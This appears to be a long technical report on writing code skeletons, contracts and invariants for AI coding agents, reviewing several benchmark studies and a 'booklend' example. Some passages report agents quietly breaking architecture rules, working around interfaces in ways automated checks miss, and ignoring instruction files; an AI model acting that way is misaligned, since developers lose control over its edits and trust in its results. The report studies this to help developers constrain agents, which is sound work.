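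### Module boundaries and permitted calls

The next step is to decide which code belongs together. In *Modular Design*, his lecture notes for a software design course, the computer scientist John Ousterhout (2018) recommends *deep* modules, which provide a lot of functionality through a small interface. His example is how Unix programs use files. Valente's *Modules Should Be Deep* lists the five functions involved, which open, read, write and close a file and move to a position in it. The code behind them handles disks, permissions, caches and simultaneous users. Developers have changed that code radically over the years but kept the five signatures.

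The interface of a *shallow* module is nearly as complicated as its code. Valente takes an extreme case from Ousterhout's book, a function called `addNullValueForAttribute` whose single line stores an empty value in a table. Anyone who knows enough to call it could write that line instead. Ousterhout blames shallow modules on the common teaching that classes should be small, and considers 200 to 2,000 lines fine for a class.

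To tell the two kinds apart, the software educator Matt Pocock suggests in *The /codebase-design Skill* imagining that the module is gone. If its complexity would reappear in every caller, the module was hiding something real, but if the complexity would disappear too, the module was only passing calls along. `Library` passes this test although it is tiny, because without it the loan desk, the reservations page and everything else that handles books would each have to keep two counts in step.

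A developer could also have divided `booklend` by the order of events, with one module for lending books and another for taking them back. Ousterhout calls this temporal decomposition and warns against it. Both modules would depend on how the library stores its counts, as the modules in Parnas's first design depended on how the index program stored its lines.

He advises making two designs and comparing them. Agents have made the second design easy to produce, and Pocock publishes instructions that have three or more sub-agents draft radically different interfaces for one module. The developer needs to say where the redesign should stop, though. One user complained that an agent with these instructions used 100,000 tokens redesigning things he had never asked about.

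Boundaries determine where code lives, but not which module may use which. Suppose the agent puts the lending code in `library.py`, where it belongs, and has `lend` email a receipt to the reader. Every file has the right contents, but now nobody can borrow a book when the mail server is down. A list of permitted calls prevents this:

```text
booklend/__init__.py      may import library
booklend/reservations.py  may import library
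booklend/library.py       may import nothing else in the package
```

The first line and a version of the third come from Golatkar and colleagues, whose package has no reservations page. With this list, code elsewhere has to send the mail after `lend` has returned. The agent can still choose the functions inside each module and the order in which they run. A signature doesn't fix that order either, but a base class that contains the control flow can.

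### Signatures and what they leave undecided

With the types and boundaries in place, the signatures are short:

```python
def lend(self, title: str, copies: int) -> bool:
    """Hand out copies, provided the shelf holds that many."""
    ...

def checkin(self, title: str, copies: int) -> None:
    """Take back copies of a title."""
    ...

def available(self, title: str) -> int:
    """Report how many copies can still be lent."""
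    ...
```

Golatkar and colleagues mention `checkin` only by name, so its parameters simply copy those of `lend`. Other modules can now call all three methods, and the agent can no longer decide, for instance, that `lend` should return the number of remaining copies. But it could write this body:

```python
def lend(self, title, copies):
    return copies <= self._available[title]
```

The function takes and returns the right types, but when there are enough copies, it returns True without lending them. The one-line description arguably forbids this, but a type checker doesn't check code against its description.

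An agent would rarely make a mistake this crude. More often, a signature is compatible with several sensible programs that treat their callers differently. UT Austin's *Use agents to expose interface ambiguity*, a set of teaching slides, demonstrates this with a rate limiter, code that prevents a client from making too many requests. Each client has a *token bucket*, which starts full and refills at a steady rate up to a cap. Each request uses tokens, and if the bucket has too few, the limiter refuses the request and removes none. With a cap of 5 and one new token per second, a request that uses 3 tokens leaves 2. Three seconds later the bucket is back at 5, and a request that uses 2 leaves 3.

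The signature is `allow(key: Key, now: Seconds, cost: Tokens) -> Decision`. A `Decision` indicates whether the request may go ahead, when to retry, and how many tokens remain. Six agents (two running Claude Haiku, two Sonnet, one Opus and one GPT-5.5) each wrote the limiter from this signature and a short description, and each limiter then processed the same 22 events. All six limiters accepted a cost of 0. Five accepted a cost of −1, which let the balance rise above the cap in four of them. Five also returned a retry time for a request for 10 tokens when the bucket could hold only 5, so a caller that uses that time will schedule a retry that can't succeed.

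Stronger models have appeared since, but no model can work out a policy that nobody has decided. Whether a free request is an error or harmless depends on the product. A developer could even mistake the agents' six similar answers for a standard.

The library has the same gap. If it owns five copies of the poems, `lend("poems", 8)` returns False, just as it does when readers have borrowed the copies, so the caller can't tell whether the same request could succeed later.

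UT Austin recommends having an agent look for such cases before it writes any code. The prompt tells it to read the limiter, a scheduler that uses it and the existing tests, and to edit nothing. It then lists each class of input with the possible results and their consequences for callers, and leaves the choices to a person. In the example, the person approves three rules:

- A cost of zero or less is an error.
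- A request larger than the bucket gets the answer "never retry", and the scheduler must not put it in its queue.
- Calls with the same timestamp count in the order in which they arrive.

Types can express the first rule and part of the second. The cost becomes a `PositiveTokens` value, which raises an error if created with zero or a negative number. A refusal contains either a number of seconds or `NeverRetry`, so a type checker can flag callers that always expect a number. Neither type stops the scheduler from queueing a request that should never be retried, so a test sends one through both modules and confirms that the queue stays empty.

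The agent's sample report in the slides also lists a conflict with another caller, `batcher.py`, which assumes that every refusal comes with a finite waiting time. Somebody has to decide whether to change that caller or keep the old behaviour, and the signature alone would not have revealed the need for that decision.

### Contracts and invariants

A contract records the decisions that don't fit into types. In slightly plainer language than Golatkar and colleagues use, the one for `lend` looks like this:

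```python
def lend(self, title: str, copies: int) -> bool:
    """Hand out copies, provided the shelf holds that many.

    Unknown title: raises KeyError.
    Result True:   _available[title] is lower by `copies`.
    Result False:  all counts are as they were.
    """
    ...
```

The earlier body now breaks the contract, because it returns True and leaves the shelf as it was. The agent can still choose the order of the checks and any helper functions. It can also write this:

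```python
    if copies > self._available[title]:
        return False
    self._available[title] -= copies
    return True
```

This body does everything the contract requires. An unknown title raises a `KeyError` because Python raises one for any missing dictionary key. But `_on_loan` appears in neither the contract nor the code. After a reader borrows two of five copies, the records show three on the shelf and none on loan. If `checkin` compares returned books with the loan count, it will reject the two copies.

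This violates the invariant that, whenever a public method returns, the available and lent copies of each title must add up to the number the library owns. Three plus zero isn't five, so the body is wrong. The rule applies only when a method returns, because the counts briefly don't add up while `lend` is changing them. Golatkar and colleagues keep such rules in a separate file, `INVARIANTS.md`, which lists the methods each rule involves. Each method's description also refers to the rule, so an agent that opens only `lend` will find it.

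Adding `self._on_loan[title] += copies` before the last line repairs the body, but the contract still allows negative loans. A call to `lend("poems", -2)` puts seven copies on the shelf and minus two on loan. This satisfies the contract because the sum is still five and `_available` is lower by minus two. The longest architecture document for `booklend` excludes this case by requiring a positive number of copies and forbidding negative counts.

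A type could have closed the hole several steps earlier. In the version of the skeleton that Golatkar and colleagues wrote in Rust, `copies` has the type `u32`, which can't hold a negative number. In Python, a class like `PositiveTokens` would exclude both negative numbers and zero. When a type can express a rule, it's usually better to put the rule there, because it then applies to every function that uses the type and nobody has to repeat it.

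If the contracts were complete, the invariant would add nothing for the methods that exist today, because `lend` would move copies from one count to the other and `checkin` would move them back, leaving the sum unchanged. The invariant guards against omissions, like the missing `_on_loan`, and covers methods that nobody has written yet. If an agent adds `report_lost` next year, that method will have no contract, but the invariant will already apply to it. To apply it, the developer will have to decide whether the library still owns a book that a reader has lost.

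One weakness of the contract is that it describes `lend` in terms of a private dictionary. If the developer later replaces the two counts with a list of loans, the contract becomes meaningless, although callers notice no difference. The contract could instead state that `lend` lowers the result of `available(title)` by `copies`, which a test can check from outside. But naming the dictionary makes clear to the agent exactly which data to change. A reasonable compromise is to describe what callers see in the contract and put rules about the stored data in the invariants.

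In experiments by Golatkar and colleagues, contracts and invariants generally helped, but excessively detailed ones made the results worse, especially with smaller models.

### How much to hand over at once

The last decision before delegating is how finely to divide the work. A developer can write a stub for every function, or define only the outer interface of a large module and let the agent design the internals.

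In *How To Make Codebases AI Agents Love*, Pocock recommends large modules, which he calls *grey-box modules*. The developer designs the interface, the agent writes the implementation, and tests constrain the behaviour. The developer can look inside but doesn't need to as long as the tests pass. They then have seven or eight modules to remember instead of hundreds of small ones that depend on each other. A developer who remembers eight interfaces can at least guess which of them a change will affect.

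The drawback is that the developer's decisions about structure end at the interface, and the code behind it can work but still be badly structured. This happened with the file Hashimoto discarded. Sparkle determined which functions the file had to provide, and the agent's code worked, so under the grey-box rule he would have had little reason to look further. He looked anyway and found state in the wrong place. Pocock could fairly reply that the view model connected two modules, so it was part of an interface and Hashimoto should have designed it himself. But then the developer has to design every type that crosses a boundary, as well as write the signatures.

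In his 2026 talk *Software Fundamentals Matter More Than Ever*, Pocock makes an exception for critical code such as finance, which he thinks deserves closer attention. *Complexity is the ceiling*, an essay in The Next Web by an engineer who leads AI development at a legal-research company, similarly argues that reviewers should check the contract, the invariants, the tests and any risky internals, but can leave the rest alone. For the online shop, that would mean reading the body of `refund` and perhaps not the code that formats the receipt.

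Small pieces are easier to test and discuss. *'A Philosophy of Software Design' by John Ousterhout* (2025), a review of the book that made deep modules popular, objects that short methods have benefits, including that each can have a clear name. A name such as `reject_unknown_title` helps explain an agent's code to someone reading it. Hashimoto also keeps tasks small because he finds the results easier to review and understand.

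A theorem from Golatkar and colleagues shows what the two choices trade against each other. For a program with *k* components, the number of tests that a user needs to be certain of success is the smallest possible value of

*N*₁ + *N*₂ + … + *N*ₖ + *J*.

Each *N* is the number of local tests for one component. *J* is the number of end-to-end tests needed to rule out components that each pass their local tests but fail together. The user can lower *J* by specifying the components more tightly, which requires more local tests.

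With one large component, *J* is zero because there are no separate components to fit together. But all the tests have to go through a single outer interface, so code that runs after an error can hide it from them. Using many small components keeps each *N* small, but *J* grows with every obligation that several of them share. If `booklend` kept the shelf counts in one module and the loan counts in another, each module could pass all its tests even though their counts implied different numbers of books.

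This suggests placing boundaries so that data in the same invariant has the same owner. The theorem leaves out the effort of writing the skeleton and reading the code afterwards, so it isn't enough to settle the question of size.

A developer can also combine large and small modules. Pocock notes that a deep module may consist of small, replaceable parts that have their own tests and that callers never see. Ousterhout also favours shorter methods, provided the code divides cleanly. A developer could therefore define a few deep modules by hand and write stubs inside them only where the code changes shared data, moves money or checks permissions. The agent can decide how to divide the rest of the code.

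If the contracts are so complete that *J* is zero, separate agents can write the components in parallel without conflicts. Usually they aren't, and the agent needs to know which guarantees its code must provide to other code. UT Austin contrasts two prompts for the rate limiter. The first lists activities: implement the function, update the tests and the scheduler, and run the tests. The second tells the agent to implement the three approved rules, read the scheduler before editing, and write a test for each rule and one that runs through both modules. It also asks for a report that connects each rule to its test, the result and the effect on callers, and lists any contradictions.

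For `booklend`, such a prompt would name the file to complete, state that the signatures and the list of permitted calls must not change, and ask for a test that checks the invariant after every public method. It should also tell the agent to stop and report if it can't write a body without changing a type. Hashimoto's agent had no such instruction and worked around the view model, and he discovered the problem only by reading the finished code.

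## Choosing how much detail to specify: what the experiments measured

The skeleton for `booklend` could contain only three signatures, or it could also include contracts and then invariants. Each addition takes the developer time to write and gives the agent more to read. Golatkar and colleagues measured how such additions affect the finished code, and their results favour more structure, up to a point. Another study found that agents did much worse when given structural requirements. Both results can be right, because a specification can either reduce the agent's work or add to it.

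### The same programs, specified in seven ways

Each experiment started from a finished program. The researchers derived several specifications from it, hid the program, and asked an agent to rebuild it from a description of the task and at most one of the specifications. The agent's score was the *pass rate*, the share of hidden tests that the rebuilt program passed. A program with a 90% pass rate may still be useless if it fails at something every user needs.

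For `booklend`, the seven conditions would look like this:

- The task description alone explains what the package is for and names its public methods.
- A list of behaviours adds examples, such as lending two of five copies and getting True.
- A test suite contains such examples as code that runs.
- A design document describes the components, data and error handling in prose.
- Function stubs give the files, types and signatures, with a short description of each function.
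- Local contracts add what each function guarantees.
- Global invariants add rules that several functions must keep together, such as the one about available and lent copies.

The list of behaviours and the test suite are behavioural specifications, while the last four conditions describe the structure.

The programs came from three benchmarks. SlopCodeBench (SCBench) supplied 35 problems. Its creators designed it to study how agents' code develops over many changes, but here the agents rebuilt only the final version of each program. SDDBench, which Golatkar and colleagues built themselves, consists of 13 real Python libraries under invented names. For example, the small database TinyDB became MicroVault. They also took 20 programs from ProgramBench, including the search tool fzf and the compression program xz. The agent could run a working copy of each of these programs but not read its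 code. Four models rebuilt the programs: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna, Qwen3.8-27B, and GLM 5.2.

| Mean pass rate of the four models | SCBench | SDDBench | ProgramBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task description alone | 71.7% | 29.0% | 64.0% |
| Best structural specification | 89.2% | 74.2% | 73.7% |

On SCBench and SDDBench, no behavioural specification raised the pass rate by more than 9.4 percentage points. Averaged over all three benchmarks, 40.7% of tests failed with the best behavioural specification and 21.0% with the best structural one.

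### Stubs compared with prose

Code-like specifications did better than prose. On SDDBench, function stubs raised the mean pass rate from 53% to 66.4%. The 53% is presumably the score of the design document, since the task description alone got only 29.0%. Stubs scored about 37 points higher than the task description, and the best specification, which added contracts and invariants, scored about eight points higher than stubs.

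Design documents of every length tested scored below the best code-like specification for the same repositories. Golatkar and colleagues wrote five versions of the document for each of nine repositories. The shortest covered only the components and what each one owns. Longer versions added the stored data, the order of checks and updates, the file layout, and finally a sketch of each file. As the documents grew, the mean pass rate rose from 61% to 71% on the SCBench repositories and from 40.1% to 52.8% on the SDDBench ones, while the agent's input grew four to seven times longer.

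The longest document for `booklend` contains nearly everything the contracts do, so a lack of information is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A stub is already part of the finished program, so the agent can copy the file and write the bodies. With a paragraph about "the inventory", the agent has to choose the names, types and parameters itself, and it may choose differently in two files.

A partial skeleton is also useful. In a smaller experiment with Sol and Luna, the researchers ranked the functions by complexity and kept the contracts for only a quarter, half or three quarters of them. Each increase in coverage raised the pass rate. Even adding a short description of each folder to a bare list of directories helped. Golatkar and colleagues also mention that *From Vibe to Spec* (He and colleagues, 2026) found benefits from structured pseudocode and from describing whole modules at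 once. Pseudocode sketches the steps inside a function, so whoever writes it makes some decisions that stubs leave to the agent.

### Signatures compared with tests

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) appear to have found the opposite for tests in *FeatureBench*. Their benchmark asks agents to add a feature to a real Python repository or build the feature from scratch. The prompt normally includes the signature of everything the tests will call. On a set of 30 tasks, removing the signatures lowered the share that Gemini 3 Pro solved from 10.0% to 3.3%, and the share that GPT-5.1-Codex solved from 20.0% to 16.7%. Keeping the signatures and also showing the agents the unit tests raised the shares to 60.0% and 63.3%, respectively.

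The losses amount to two of the 30 tasks for one model and one for the other, so they are weak evidence about the value of signatures. The gain from tests is too large to be chance, but the same tests graded the work, so an agent could run them and correct its code until they passed. Golatkar and colleagues kept their grading tests hidden, which is closer to a developer's situation, because nobody has a complete set of tests for a program that doesn't exist yet.

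Unit tests also reveal structure. A test that checks that `lend("poems", 2)` returns True shows the function's name, arguments and return type. If a developer can write such tests for a component before the agent starts, they are probably more useful than another paragraph of contract. But the developer must choose the signature before writing them.

### When the agent can run the original

Skeletons might improve results only because they contain more information about what the program should do. ProgramBench helps to separate this effect from the value of structure, because the agent can run the original program on any input and see the output. With this access but no skeleton, the models passed 64.0% of the tests. Adding a skeleton with contracts raised that to 70.9%, and adding invariants raised it to 73.7%.

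Golatkar and colleagues then restricted how often the agent could run the original. Agents given a skeleton and only 20 runs did better than agents given no skeleton and either 160 well-chosen examples or unlimited runs. In another experiment, the researchers held back about a quarter of each program's tests for grading and gave the agents increasing shares of the rest. More tests helped, but even when agents had all the remaining tests, the average program failed some of the hidden ones.

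The difficulty seems to be choosing which inputs to try. An agent that can run a compression program may never try an empty or damaged file. A stub named `recover_damaged_block` would suggest trying a damaged one, even though the stub contains no example.

The gain on ProgramBench is just under ten points, compared with 45 on SDDBench. The smaller gain probably better reflects what structure itself contributes. A Python library's tests call its functions by name, and a README may not mention every name they use. An agent that chooses another name fails the test even if its code is right, and stubs prevent this. Zhou and colleagues put signatures in their prompts for this reason. A real library's skeleton might also help a model recall the original from its training data, and Golatkar and colleagues admit that renaming the library doesn't rule this out.

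### A cheaper model with a detailed skeleton

Luna, the smaller model, gained the most from detailed invariants. With them, it passed 90% of the SCBench tests instead of 67%, and 79.5% of the SDDBench tests instead of 21.1%. It was still between 5.0 and 8.2 points behind Sol's best results, but cost about one fifteenth as much on SCBench and one twenty-sixth as much on SDDBench.

These costs cover only the tokens the agent used while writing the program, not the work of producing the specification, which matters a great deal if a person has to do it. Mitchell Hashimoto's update notice for Ghostty took $15.98 in model usage and about eight hours of his time. A model fifteen times cheaper would have saved him about $15, which wouldn't pay for half an hour of writing contracts at a typical developer's rate. The saving becomes worthwhile when the skeleton exists anyway or when agents will use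 it many times.

Adding correct but overly detailed contracts to the best skeleton lowered the pass rate, especially for smaller models. With a longer prompt, an agent may miss or misapply something that it would have followed in a shorter one. The mathematical argument for skeletons doesn't account for this because it treats the agent as working through a list of candidate programs, where a true statement about the program only eliminates wrong candidates and so can't hurt on average.

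Golatkar and colleagues don't give a length at which detail becomes harmful, and it probably varies with the model and the program. A contract that describes the body line by line is probably worth trimming, because the developer has already written the function in English and the agent has to translate it into code.

### What happened to the shape of the code

Programs can pass their tests and still be a mess inside, so the researchers also measured *code erosion*, the share of a program's complexity held in functions that are themselves highly complex. It builds on *cyclomatic complexity*, which is one plus the number of decisions in a function, such as `if` statements and loops. Each function gets the weight

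complexity × √(number of lines),

and erosion is the share of the total weight that belongs to functions with a complexity above 10.

Suppose a program has one 100-line function with a complexity of 20, and ten 16-line functions with a complexity of 4 each. The large function weighs 20 × 10 = 200. The small ones weigh 4 × 4 = 16 each, or 160 together. Erosion is 200 / 360, or about 0.56.

That is the average erosion on SCBench when the agents received signatures, down from 0.66 with the task description alone. On SDDBench, signatures lowered erosion from 0.41 to 0.24. Behavioural specifications raised it to as much as 0.73 on SCBench and 0.43 on SDDBench. One possible reason is that an agent given a long list of examples adds a branch for each one to an existing function. The share of duplicated or padded code varied much less between the conditions.

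Part of this improvement follows almost automatically from the experiment's design. An agent that fills in thirty stubs ends up with at least thirty functions, and the divisions between them came from existing programs. Erosion is also easy to reduce without improving the code. Splitting the large function above into three pieces with complexities of 7, 7 and 8 would bring erosion to zero but leave the logic as tangled as before. Lower erosion is a good sign, but it doesn't show that a developer could foresee what a change would affect.

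### Limits of the skeleton experiments

Golatkar and colleagues report pass rates, erosion, verbosity and cost, but not how often the agents kept to the signatures, module boundaries and permitted calls they were given. This is the most important gap in the results, because an agent could have moved data to another module or added a forbidden import and still scored well. The researchers note that a program written from a specification may violate it. The contracts were text in the functions' descriptions. No program checked them, and only the agent itself or another model judged whether the code met them.

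The experiments took every skeleton from a program that already worked, so its data types could hold everything the program needed and no function lacked a parameter. Hashimoto had no such guarantee when he wrote his stubs for Ghostty, and the view model underneath them turned out to be wrong. The results therefore show how much a good skeleton helps an agent. A developer's first attempt will usually help less, and a bad skeleton could do harm.

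The researchers didn't measure how long a person would take to write such a skeleton, or whether anyone understood the resulting code better. Amazon's commercial interest in specifications is a reason for caution here too. The models tested are also older than GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Because the smaller model gained so much, stronger models may gain less in pass rate, but nobody has repeated the experiments with them.

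### Why added requirements lowered scores in another study

In *Constraint decay*, Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026) had agents repeatedly build the server for a blogging site, with different structural requirements each time. Every prompt contained the same description of the site's interface, about 500 lines long, which defined 19 operations on articles, comments, users, profiles and tags, including the fields of each response and the code for each error. Every prompt also named a web framework, the library that receives requests and passes them to the program.

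The researchers also imposed up to three requirements on the agent. The first was to divide the code into four layers, from the functions that handle web requests down to the data, with each layer depending only on the one below. The second was to store everything in a particular database, either PostgreSQL or SQLite. The third was to use a particular *object-relational mapper*, a library that translates between objects in the program and rows in the database. The researchers then tested every version with the same 291 checks, sending it requests from outside.

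Eight combinations of a model and an agent program passed more than half of the checks when the prompt named only the framework. Their average pass rate fell from about 78% with that prompt to about 49% with all three requirements, a loss of 30 percentage points. The strongest result came from the model MiniMax-M2.5, which fell from 95.6% to 78.6%.

To find out what caused the loss, Dente and colleagues compared pairs of tasks that differed in a single requirement:

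| Added requirement | Average change in checks passed |
|---|---|
| Four layers | −9.1 points |
| PostgreSQL | −19.3 points |
| SQLite | −14.3 points |
| Object-relational mapper for Python | −1.5 points |
| Object-relational mapper for JavaScript | −0.6 points |

The database requirement caused most of the loss. It is only partly about structure, because it also adds a component that the program must create, fill and query correctly. Without it, an agent could keep the articles in memory. The rule about layers, which is closest to what a skeleton specifies, caused a smaller but still noticeable loss.

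When the agents failed, their programs usually had the required structure but didn't work. Automatic checks tested for the layers, the database and the mapper, and a program that broke a rule scored zero. When the researchers removed this penalty, the average loss shrank only from 30 points to 28. For one of the models, about a quarter of the logic errors were database queries that ran but returned the wrong results, and another fifth were crashes in the code that accessed the database.

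This is better evidence of instruction-following than anything in the skeleton experiments, though the checks were lenient. A program needed only three of the four layers to pass, and the dependency check covered only upward imports. The prompt allowed only the services layer to use the data-access layer, but a request handler that skipped the services and read the data directly would still pass.

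The choice of framework had an even larger effect than the layers. For the three models tested on every framework, programs in Flask passed 49.3% of the checks on average, while those in FastAPI passed 24.2%. Dente and colleagues attribute this to frameworks such as FastAPI and Django relying more on conventions that the code doesn't spell out. Developers usually pick a framework for other reasons, but it is part of the structure that the agent has to work within.

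### Information that helps and requirements that cost

The two studies started from different amounts of information. In the blogging experiment, the agent already had a complete description of what the tests would check. The requirement that the code have four layers added no information about what a request for an article should return, and the agent still had to design every function in those layers and get them to work together. The models processed an average of about 1.0 million tokens per attempt with only a framework specified, and 3.1 million with all the requirements.

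In the skeleton experiments, the agent began with much less information, and the skeleton supplied details it would otherwise have had to guess. The stubs contained the names, types and division of work from a program that had already passed the tests. Even on ProgramBench, where the agent could observe the program's behaviour, the skeleton meant it didn't have to work out a suitable way to divide the work.

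One result in the blogging study fits this explanation particularly well. GPT-5.2 passed 27.1% of the checks when it had to use layers and PostgreSQL, but 48.0% when it also had to use the mapper. Dente and colleagues suggest that the extra requirement made the intended way of reading and writing data clearer. Each figure comes from only 12 attempts, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

In the shop example, the signature `refund(order: Order, amount: int) -> Refund` specifies the function's inputs and output, so the agent doesn't have to guess them. A rule that all refunds must go through a message queue gives the agent more code to write. The shop may still need the queue, and it certainly needs to keep customers' orders in a database rather than in memory, even if these requirements lower test scores. But the developer should expect more mistakes in that part of the code and test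 it more thoroughly. Supplying stubs for the functions that use the queue, along with the rule, may also help, although neither study tested that combination.

### Which format suits which model

Canedo described the same architecture in five formats: ordinary prose, diagrams with numbered rules, OpenAPI (a standard format for web interfaces), a notation for architecture models, and TypeScript interfaces with rules about imports. The TypeScript interfaces are the closest to a skeleton. The architecture was for his task-management program, which has an event bus and 25 web routes. Each of six models built the program three times from each description, for a total of 90 attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the results out of 10, and a script counted how many of the 25 routes had code to handle them.

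| Model | Score, prose | Score, TypeScript | Routes, prose | Routes, TypeScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.42 | 8.42 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 7.33 | 7.50 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.58 | 7.08 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5-mini | 6.08 | 6.83 | 85% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.83 | 4.50 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.75 | 6.67 | 33% | 100% |

The format made little difference for the two strongest models. Sonnet averaged between 8.33 and 8.50 with all five formats, though it used less than half as many tokens with prose as with diagrams. Weaker models generally did better with more formal specifications, and Gemini 2.5 Flash went from a third of the routes to all of them. Canedo attributes this to TypeScript interfaces already being code, so a weak model can implement them one by one without first interpreting a description.

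The script only counted routes, which makes that result less impressive than it looks. Gemini 2.5 Flash never ran its finished program, so some of those routes may not have worked. The interfaces also didn't help every model, since Gemini 2.5 Pro got its lowest score with them. Each combination had only three attempts, so one bad attempt can change the average a lot. Canedo wrote all five descriptions himself and considers them equivalent, but an interface has to state the type of every parameter, while a paragraph can leave some types vague.

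Canedo found that strong models can manage with prose, but in the skeleton experiments stubs beat prose on average. Differences in the tasks and models may explain this. Canedo's program was small and new, and many versions of it would have been acceptable. The agents in the skeleton experiments had to reproduce an existing program closely enough to pass tests they couldn't see, and prose leaves more room for mistakes when an exact name or error matters. Two of the four models in those experiments were also in the size or price range where format tends to matter.

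With all five formats, agents had trouble with the same cross-cutting flow: when somebody comments on a task, the program should notify the person assigned to it. The comment service doesn't have that person's identity, and the architecture forbids it from calling the task service to get it. Some agents with the prose description invented workarounds, and others quietly broke the rule. In the best attempts with diagrams, the router, which receives the web requests, looked up the assigned person and passed that information along when it created the comment. The typed interfaces helped by showing what data each method could accept. But if the developer forgets to include a parameter for the assigned person, the agent has to work around the interface or change it.

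An automatic check can miss such a workaround. In 11 of the 90 attempts, Canedo's script found no violations, but the judge gave the program 5 or less for following the rules. In some of these programs, the router handled coordination that belonged on the event bus. In others, one service received another as an argument at startup, which let it call that service directly without importing it.

### What happened when the agent could delete the structure

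*RHO* (Elmaaroufi, Svegliato and colleagues, 2026) offers rare evidence on whether a program's structure lasts when nothing protects it. The researchers used a coding agent to improve a program that controls simulated robot arms. In each round, the agent edited a copy of the program, the simulator scored it, and the system kept the versions that scored well. The seven tasks included stacking cubes, wiping up a spill and handing an object from one arm to the other.

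One run began with typed stubs that a coding agent had written across several files: a router that chose the right code for each task, separate modules for groups of tasks, and shared helper functions. Another run began with a single function that only reported that it was a stub. Both used GPT-5.5 and the same instructions, which allowed the agent to create, edit or delete files.

After 200 rounds, the best program from the first run still had its router, shared helpers and task modules, and the agent had added a module for robotics functions. In the other run, everything ended up in one enormous function, which the agent rarely tried to divide. The program with modules succeeded in 70.0% of 700 trials, compared with 63.9% for the one without.

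The difference in structure is more informative than the difference in success. Each starting point had only one run, and the run with modules cost an estimated $2,821, compared with $1,665 for the other, despite having fewer rounds. The comparison suggests that agents tend to extend whatever structure they find, so a few lines at the start can have a lasting effect. Similarly, with Sagenschneider's sixty business rules, the place the framework provided for new code largely determined where the agent put it. The comparison doesn't prove that a person has to write the stubs.

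Stricter forms of structure did worse. Elmaaroufi and colleagues required the model Qwen3.6-27B to write its program as a *finite state machine*, a fixed set of states with rules for moving between them. This constrained how the logic itself worked, whereas the stubs specified where each kind of code went. The model succeeded in 18.1% of the trials, compared with 35.0% when it could choose the form. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 33.9% when it had to organise its code as a tree of conditions and actions, but there was no free-form run with the same model for comparison.

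Clutter can still build up in a place set aside for code. In separate experiments with household objects, the robot program grew from 427 to 2,016 lines over 30 rounds, mostly through special cases for particular objects and fixed grasping positions. When the researchers moved the objects, many of these special cases failed.

### Matching the detail to the model

For a strong model, the developer can start with the shared data types, the modules and their permitted calls, and the signatures at the boundaries between modules. Contracts are worth adding where a function changes shared data or where several behaviours would be reasonable, as when a request to the rate limiter can never succeed. Invariants belong in the first version too, because they are short and each covers many functions. Ordinary prose is enough for the rest of the design, particularly in a new program where exact names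 don't matter. With such a model, the developer writes the skeleton mainly to decide the structure, since the agent can probably produce working code without it.

A small or cheap model needs more of the skeleton in code. It should get a stub with exact types for nearly every function, and contracts for the complicated ones. A general instruction to "follow a layered architecture" leaves it with design work that it handles badly. But excessive detail also hurts small models most, so each contract should be brief, and the developer should give the agent one module at a time instead of the whole specification. The advice to give it one module at a time is inferred from the results, as none of the studies compared the two approaches.

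A cheaper model may not save money. In Canedo's experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 used 735,000 tokens per attempt, compared with Sonnet's 640,000, and scored almost two points lower. Haiku used many of those tokens to fix one compilation error after another. It makes sense to give a larger model the bare stubs for a single module and compare the total cost, including the developer's time, before writing thirty contracts for a small model.

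With either kind of model, the agent's failures are the best guide to what to add. If the agent misinterprets what a function should return, the function needs a more precise type or contract. If two functions each work as they should but handle the same data inconsistently, an invariant is missing. If the agent gets a detailed function wrong in a new way each time, the description may already be too long, and a local test with the expected result will probably help more than another sentence.

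## Keeping the agent inside the skeleton

A developer who tells the agent not to change the interfaces is relying on it to obey. The instruction is text in the model's input, alongside the task, the code and the output of earlier commands, and no program checks the agent's edits against it. Suppose the shop wants to record a reason for every refund. The easiest way is to add a `reason` parameter to `refund`, and the agent may add it even if it read "do not change signatures" an hour ago.

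In the mathematical argument for skeletons, a rule eliminates every program that breaks it. Golatkar and colleagues point out that a prompt can't guarantee this; it only changes how likely the model is to write such a program. Excluding the program altogether requires something other than the model to check the edit or block it.

### Instruction files

Most coding agents start each session by reading a file of standing instructions, usually called `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`. The file is quick to write and can contain rules that no simple program could check, such as "keep payment logic out of the reports". Anthropic describes the file for its own agent, Claude Code, as "context, not enforced configuration", and gives "no guarantee of strict compliance", especially when instructions are vague or contradict each other. It recommends keeping the file under 200 lines, because agents follow longer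 files less reliably. Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* suggests moving rules about one part of the codebase into separate files that load only when the agent works there.

*ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) measured how well an agent follows such a file. The agent, running GPT-5.2, worked on 300 reported issues from 12 Python projects. A language model had compiled an instruction file for each project from its contributor guides, linter settings and automated builds. With only the file to guide it, the agent broke at least one rule in 99 of the 300 finished patches.

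The file may also be wrong about the code. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* compared instruction files from 3,346 open-source projects with the code they describe. Of 41,090 references to files and folders, only about 2.2% were real errors. Rules about imports were much less accurate. Of 184 such rules, 33 (18%) were already broken on the day they were written, usually by older code. One project told agents not to import a standard JSON package in business code, but that code already imported it in 107 places. The team had apparently described the architecture it wanted. The study didn't test whether agents follow the rule or the existing code when the two conflict. A skeleton written before the code avoids this conflict, but one added to an existing program may not.

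After the rules were written, only 14 of 7,480 commits to code covered by a rule added a violation. The rate was 0.29% for commits with visible signs of an agent and 0.16% for the others, but 14 cases are too few to show a real difference. Sharma's rate of one patch in three is much higher, partly because it includes rules about style and commands as well as structure. Many of the 7,480 commits had probably also passed a review. An agent may therefore break a given import rule only occasionally, but later code can copy the violation.

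### A declared write scope

A *write scope* defines which files the agent may change, and the program that runs the model enforces it. In Claude Code, a "deny" rule refuses an edit and an "ask" rule makes the agent wait for a person's approval. Anthropic notes that Claude Code applies these rules itself, so they don't depend on what the model decides. The shop's settings could include this:

```json
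{
  "permissions": {
    "deny": ["Edit(/shop/skeleton.py)", "Edit(/checks/**)"],
    "ask":  ["Edit(/pyproject.toml)"]
  }
}
```

These rules apply to whole files, which causes a difficulty. The `refund` stub has its signature and its body in the same file, so a developer can't protect one and let the agent write the other. The solution is to state the signature a second time in a protected file:

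```python
# shop/skeleton.py: the types, and the shape of each function
RefundFunction = Callable[[Order, int], Refund]

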